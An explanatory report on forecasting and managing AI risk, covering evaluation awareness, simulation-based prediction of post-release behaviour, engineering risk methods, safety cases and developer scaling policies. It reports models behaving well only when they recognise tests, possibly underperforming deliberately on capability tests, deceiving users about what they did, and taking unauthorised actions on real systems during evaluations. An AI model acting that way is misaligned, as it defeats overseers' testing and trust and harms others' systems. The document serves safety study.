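| The model reasons about how people are overseeing it | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The first row covers tests of both ability and alignment, while the other two cover only alignment tests. The copy of the model relied largely on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out what the model could do.

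Suppose that a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, the measured rate will be 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of what it would be if the model recognised none. Running more tests would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct this error.

This is an extreme case, because a model that can recognise a test does not necessarily act on it. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but its reasoning mentioned this in at most about a quarter of cases. Nobody knows how often it recognised a test without mentioning it. However, Williams and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested was more likely to affect the model's decisions in alignment tests than in simulated conversations with users.

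The bias can also make a model look less capable than it is. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, for example to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic also says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can currently measure.

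Making tests more realistic, the obvious remedy, carries its own risks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that in 2026 AI models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions on other organisations' real systems. Anthropic has since paused many tests that give models internet access, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. This makes testing safer but less like the conditions in which people use the models.

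### Where tests predicted behaviour in use

Williams and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a developer can predict how a model will behave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about what the model had done. After the new model's release, they counted again in real conversations with it. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

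The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Across three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For the types that OpenAI's usual tests also cover, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual tests 54 per cent, little better than chance. The usual tests consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so they represent difficult cases much better than typical ones.

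The new method also made the test hard to recognise. GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in the simulated conversations as in real ones, with all three measures within a factor of 2.6.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A forecast of no change from one model to the next would also get most of the large differences right. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast on only 11 of the 20 types and no better on average, but it was more accurate on 8 of the 11 types where behaviour had changed by at least half.

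The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real product, and calculate that without such differences their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. If they are right, better engineering can remove most of the error. However, a developer would not have known before release which of the 20 predictions was wrong.

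Simulation is harder for AI agents, which edit files and use other software, because their next step depends on what those tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool use. A model asked to identify the real transcript in a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce. When the imitating model lacked that information, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

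Outside researchers, who cannot see a company's private conversations, can use a weaker version of the method that relies on public chats. With a collection from 2023 and 2024, it correctly predicted 64 per cent of the time which of two models would misbehave more. Its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data.

The method provides little information about very rare behaviour, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also points out. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues put the lowest rate they could expect to detect at about 3 in 100,000, which would mean about 3,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

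Combining the two forecasting methods might help. Real conversations could supply the representative questions that Jones and colleagues' method needs, and their line could extend the results to rarer behaviour. The combination would still depend on future users resembling past ones. Williams and colleagues, who tested successive models of the GPT-5 series, caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do, because old conversations may never require the new ability.

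## Estimating risk without assuming linearity

Engineers can rely less on linear assumptions by adding a margin to a calculated probability, checking whether harm is accelerating, looking for dangerous interactions between parts that work properly, or extending the tested range in small steps. AI developers and researchers have begun to borrow from these methods, but most of the methods need data that is not yet available for AI.

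### A margin for unknown risk

Space programmes routinely keep a reserve for cost, schedule and weight, but have not usually required one for the calculated probability of a disaster. Benjamin and colleagues propose such a margin for new systems. An agency first decides the highest total risk it will accept when the system enters use. It then divides this figure to find how much known risk a design may have:

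allowed known risk = acceptable total risk / (1 + margin ratio)

The margin ratio is the expected size of the unknown and underappreciated risk compared with the known risk. It depends on how an organisation works as well as on what it builds:

| Conditions (simplified) | Margin ratio |
|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and the risk has levelled off | 0 |
| New system, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, no significantly new technology | About 1 |
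| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and an inclusive management | About 2 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, a hierarchical management | About 4 |
| Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, technology well beyond past experience | Up to 9 |

Suppose an agency will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a new spacecraft on each flight, and a PRA gives 1 in 300. Without a margin, the design passes. With a margin ratio of 4, the estimated total risk is five times the PRA figure, or 1 in 60, and the design fails. With a ratio of 1, the total is twice the PRA figure, or 1 in 150, and the design passes. The decision therefore depends on the ratio, which comes mostly from a few rocket programmes.

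Benjamin and colleagues use a multiplier because fixing a known problem often reduces unknown ones too. After the loss of Columbia, NASA began photographing the shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage. This also helped protect against damage from tiny meteoroids and space debris. A narrow fix doesn't have this benefit. If the spacecraft's engineers halve the known risk by replacing one valve, the multiplier also halves the estimated unknown risk, and the estimated total becomes 1 in 120. If the unknown risk has not changed, the true total is about 1 in 67.

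Applying a multiplier also doesn't make a bad starting estimate reliable. Multiplying NASA management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 by ten would have given 1 in 10,000, but the later model put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues limit the method to systems that have a full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) whose results are consistent with experience of similar systems. Advanced AI meets neither condition, so multiplying a developer's guess by five would not give a reliable estimate.

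### Checking whether harm accelerates

In a 2012 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Nassim Taleb and colleagues proposed a simple check for stress tests, in which analysts calculate what a bank would lose in an imagined crisis. The check compares the loss at a middle level of stress with the average of the losses at a lower and a higher level, equally far away:

excess = (harm at low stress + harm at high stress) / 2 − harm at middle stress

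An excess of zero is what a straight line would give, and a positive excess means that harm is convex over this range. Here are two invented banks, with losses in billions of dollars:

| Fall in house prices | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2 |
| 20% | 3 | 4 |
| 30% | 9 | 6 |
| Excess | 2 | 0 |

Bank A's losses accelerate as the fall deepens, and at 30 per cent they are one and a half times Bank B's. But a regulator who tested only a 20 per cent fall would conclude that Bank A was safer.

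The sign of the excess can be right even when the losses are wrong. If the model understates every loss at Bank A by half, the excess falls from 2 to 1 but remains positive. The check is therefore useful when analysts trust the shape of a model more than its exact results. It doesn't help if the model gets the shape wrong, for example by leaving out loans that fail only in a deep crisis.

On the Millennium Bridge, the same test would have given a warning well below the threshold of 160 walkers. In the earlier example, the sway was 1 on the empty bridge, about 1.5 with 50 walkers and 2.7 with 100. The average of the first and last values is 1.8, which is about 0.4 more than the sway with 50 walkers. This shows that the sway grows faster as walkers are added, but not how many walkers it would take for the sway to run out of control.

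The spacing of the three levels also matters. For a smooth curve, the excess is roughly ½f″(x)h², where h is the distance between levels, so halving h cuts the excess to about a quarter, and noise may hide it. Wider spacing makes the excess easier to detect but requires reliable results under more extreme conditions. The calculation cannot detect a jump beyond the highest level, so Bank B's excess would still be zero if its main lender would withdraw after a 35 per cent fall in house prices.

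### Unsafe interactions between working parts

Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents that can happen when nothing has broken. Ale and Slater describe her broader proposal as a shift from preventing errors to enforcing constraints on how components behave and interact.

An analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of which people, programs and devices control which others. For each command in the diagram, the analyst considers four possibilities:

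- Nobody gives the command when the system needs it.
- Someone gives it in conditions where it does harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

The analyst then works out how each dangerous case could arise and writes a constraint to prevent it.

At Chernobyl, a fault tree for the emergency shutdown would have traced how the control rods could fail to enter the core. An STPA analyst would also have looked for conditions in which inserting them was dangerous. One such condition was having most of the rods fully raised, because of their graphite ends. Similarly, in the Iberian blackout, disconnecting a power plant protected its equipment but raised the voltage on the rest of the grid.

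These examples are easy to find after the accident. Evidence from fair comparisons is mixed. In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and John Thomas say that STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found in the same systems, and many more, often involving software. They developed the method, so they are not neutral. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied both STPA and failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the ways each part can fail, to a car's collision-avoidance system and got similar results. Finding more scenarios would not in itself show that a method prevents more accidents.

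STPA does not produce a probability, so it can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable or which of two dangers to spend money on first. The number of checks also grows quickly. A system with 100 commands requires 400 checks, and repeating each one for all 32 combinations of five yes-or-no conditions raises the total to 12,800. Ale and Slater also question whether organisations that leave the obvious causes of accidents in place would act on intricate scenarios.

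Chin recommends STPA for AI risks that involve feedback, cascades or unforeseen interactions. Suppose an AI agent can change a company's software, and a second program reviews its actions once an hour. Both work as designed, but if a change reaches every customer in ten minutes, the review can come too late. Testing the two programs separately would not reveal this problem. An analyst using STPA would set the constraint that no change goes out before it is reviewed.

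### Small steps with a stopping rule

Test pilots extend an aircraft's known safe speed range in small steps. One danger they look for is flutter, a vibration of the wings or tail that draws energy from the airflow, much as the Tacoma Narrows deck did. After each step, engineers measure the damping and decide whether to go faster.

A stopping rule turns this into a procedure. Suppose the team will fly the next step only if damping would stay above 2 per cent even if it fell by twice as much as in the last step:

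| Speed | Damping | Fall since last step | Damping at next step if the fall doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km/h | 5.0% | – | – |
| 420 km/h | 4.6% | 0.4 | 3.8% |
| 440 km/h | 4.0% | 0.6 | 2.8% |
| 460 km/h | 3.2% | 0.8 | 1.6% |

The team stops at 460 km/h. A straight line through the last two measurements would put the start of flutter at 540 km/h. If the fall keeps growing by 0.2 at each step, flutter starts between 500 and 520 km/h.

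The team still extrapolates, but only over a short distance, where a straight line is fairly accurate, and it measures the slope again each time.

Proceeding in steps works only if something measurable changes before the damage happens and the team can go back. Neither condition holds for a system that changes abruptly within one step. The team also has to decide in advance what result would make it stop. OceanGate had no such rule when it kept diving after the loud bang on dive 80, and NASA adjusted its idea of acceptable O-ring damage to fit the damage it found.

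An AI developer can increase training compute, the access it gives a model or the number of users in small steps. But a small increase in one of these can greatly increase the model's ability, and further training can hide bad behaviour without removing it. So a steady series of test results does not justify the next step.

### Risk models for AI

Most of these methods work best when analysts can say in advance what a failure would look like. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider the difficulty of doing this the main obstacle to using ordinary PRA for AI. A reactor has a limited set of parts and operating conditions, while a language model has many uses and can make mistakes that look like correct answers.

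Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) so that assessors work through four categories instead of a list of components: what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. They then give each risk a band instead of a single probability, and record their assumptions. The method makes it harder to overlook a whole class of danger, but the bands still depend largely on judgement.

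Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of quantifying risk. One is to write detailed scenarios and estimate the likelihood and harm of each. The other is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram that links events by the probability of each given the others, to help set risk thresholds. Such a network can represent a cause shared by several events. Suppose an attack has three steps, and there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI model is good enough to help seriously with all of them. Each step succeeds 60 per cent of the time with that help and 5 per cent without it, which averages to 10.5 per cent. Multiplying the three averages as if the steps were unrelated gives about a 1 in 860 chance of a successful attack, but the true chance is about 1 in 46.

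The network's accuracy depends on its probabilities, which experts find hard to estimate. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that most published estimates cover only what an AI model can do. A risk model can use a test score as an input, but estimating the probability of harm also requires information about who would misuse the AI model, what they would target, and what would stop them.

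*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) questions whether analysts can list the possible disasters at all. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Probabilities mean little if most of the danger is in the last group. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each.

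US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a specific street corner in Atlanta. Such details make the losses easier to estimate, but they can make an unlikely scenario seem likely. Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to be independent, and they expect the process to reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency.

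After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues listed open questions, including how to structure the risk models, how much detail to include, how to combine test results with expert opinion, and who should build and oversee the models. Validation may be the hardest problem. Researchers could compare the Reactor Safety Study's estimates with thousands of reactor-years of operation, but there is no similar record of AI catastrophes. They can check individual links, such as whether an AI model helps people complete one step of an attack, but accurate links do not prove that the risk model is complete.

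Touzet and colleagues studied how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations use risk models. All five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They want the same for AI, but accept that current AI models are too opaque for strong guarantees and call for research into provably safe AI systems.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to justify going ahead, so the absence of an accident is not enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a distant goal because new complexity emerges at each level of AI ability. For the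 same reason, a safety argument for one model may not apply to the next.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to a safety case. It makes eight main claims about the danger that a model will work against its developers, and gives supporting arguments for each. Two of these claims are that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that abilities or tendencies will change suddenly with scale.

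Such an argument is weaker if the same mistake could defeat several parts of it. Suppose three checks each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose that 5 percentage points of each check's 20 per cent come from the chance that the model recognises all three as tests and behaves well. If their other errors are independent, all three miss it about 5.4 per cent of the time.

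Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases can't replace risk models. A safety case is meant to support a particular claim, and it need not cover every path to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They would use risk models as evidence within safety cases.

Other critics doubt that anyone can judge the arguments reliably. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says that METR questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, as the collider case showed, but a reader then needs another reason to believe it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that disputed judgements are currently unavoidable in risk assessment. He would rather limit the compute that companies can use for AI research, since compute is easier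 to define than an adequate safety argument. Such a limit would avoid those disputes but also restrict harmless research.

### Thresholds and buffers in developers' policies

The main developers' early safety policies resembled the stepwise method. They scheduled tests by growth in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, called for them after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold in its 2024 framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch improvements made after the main training.

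How long these intervals last depends on the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold a year, in which case doubling the rate of progress would mean growth of 81-fold:

| Test after effective compute grows | Interval at 9-fold a year | Interval at 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4-fold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
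| 6-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Anthropic's first policy also aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level that would trigger an alarm in testing and the level Anthropic considered dangerous. A model just below the alarm level could grow fourfold before its next test, leaving a factor of 1.5. At ninefold growth a year, that would allow about 2.2 months to prepare safeguards, and at 81-fold growth, about five weeks. These estimates hold only if danger rises smoothly with compute. If an ability appears abruptly, a model could go from below the alarm level to the dangerous level between two tests.

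Anthropic has since moved away from fixed safety levels. Its current policy says AI is developing too fast for the company to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not cause a catastrophe. This is more flexible, but Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide.

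One threshold in Anthropic's policy is still numerical. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated enough to require much stronger protections if progress is double what it would expect without AI's help and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, which is just below the threshold, with a margin of error that extends well above it. The policy says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding protections. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

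OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty with its model Astra. The company's framework classes a model as critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. In August 2026, early tests could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Before reaching a final judgement, OpenAI tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new standard, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). About three weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the critical threshold.

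OpenAI gained those three weeks of extra protection because it treated "we cannot rule it out" as a reason to act. Anthropic's rule for automated research applies only if the company determines that the threshold has been met, so an estimate of 1.9 with a wide margin of error need not trigger it. OpenAI's rule causes more false alarms. If one model in ten is dangerous, and a test fails to rule out danger for every dangerous model and for 20 per cent of safe ones, about two alarms in three are false. That may be acceptable if the response is tighter security, but less so if it is a long halt.

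Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal). It is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023.

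These decisions were voluntary. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

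### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legal limits on that pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for laws on risk assessment, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and for a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

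A fixed wait before a new AI model can be used for research limits how fast a feedback loop can run. If every doubling of capability needs a new model, doublings can never come faster than one per waiting period. A 90-day wait would limit growth to about 17-fold a year and a 60-day wait to about 70-fold. A 14-day wait would still allow 26 doublings a year, so it would hardly restrain an explosion. A single new model could also be several doublings better than the last, and then even the longer waits would allow much faster growth.

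The AI Futures Project has modelled the likely effects. All of its figures are medians from wide ranges:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points |

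The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The model's estimate and Amodei's view can both be right, since a delay can set one company back significantly and still barely affect when dangerous AI arrives.

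Like a pause between test flights, the six weeks are more useful than the delay alone if people use them to find and fix problems. Anthropic says that it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, though the number of fixes doesn't measure how serious the problems were.

Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The 14-day rule exempts safety and security research, so Anthropic decides which work it covers. Evaluators with access to the company's systems could check this.

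### The costs of margins and invented numbers

Caution also has drawbacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute. Too large a safety margin can also lead to more deaths. Suppose an AI system for hospitals would prevent 100 deaths a year, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that kills 20,000 people. The expected loss is 20 deaths a year, so the system is worth using. Multiplying the estimated risk by five as a safety margin raises the expected loss to 100 deaths a year, equal to the number prevented, and multiplying it by ten rules the system out. If the true risk is only twice the estimate, ruling the system out results in a net 60 additional deaths a year.

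The same comparison is a poor guide when a failure would be irreversible. A hospital can reduce an overly cautious margin the next year, but nobody could correct a margin that proved too small to prevent human extinction. People who consider extinction plausible have reason to give up a lot to prevent it. Amodei and Lifland both consider it plausible, but they disagree about how much to give up. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

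Putting numbers on such a disagreement can make it clearer, but it can also hide how little anyone knows. Suppose a risk model multiplies ten probabilities, each of which could be twice or half the expert's estimate. If the errors are unrelated, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of five to ten. If the experts are all too optimistic for the same reason, the result could be about 1,000 times too low. Giving the answer as 0.37 per cent hides this uncertainty. A range, with a list of the assumptions that affect it most, would show readers where to look for better evidence.
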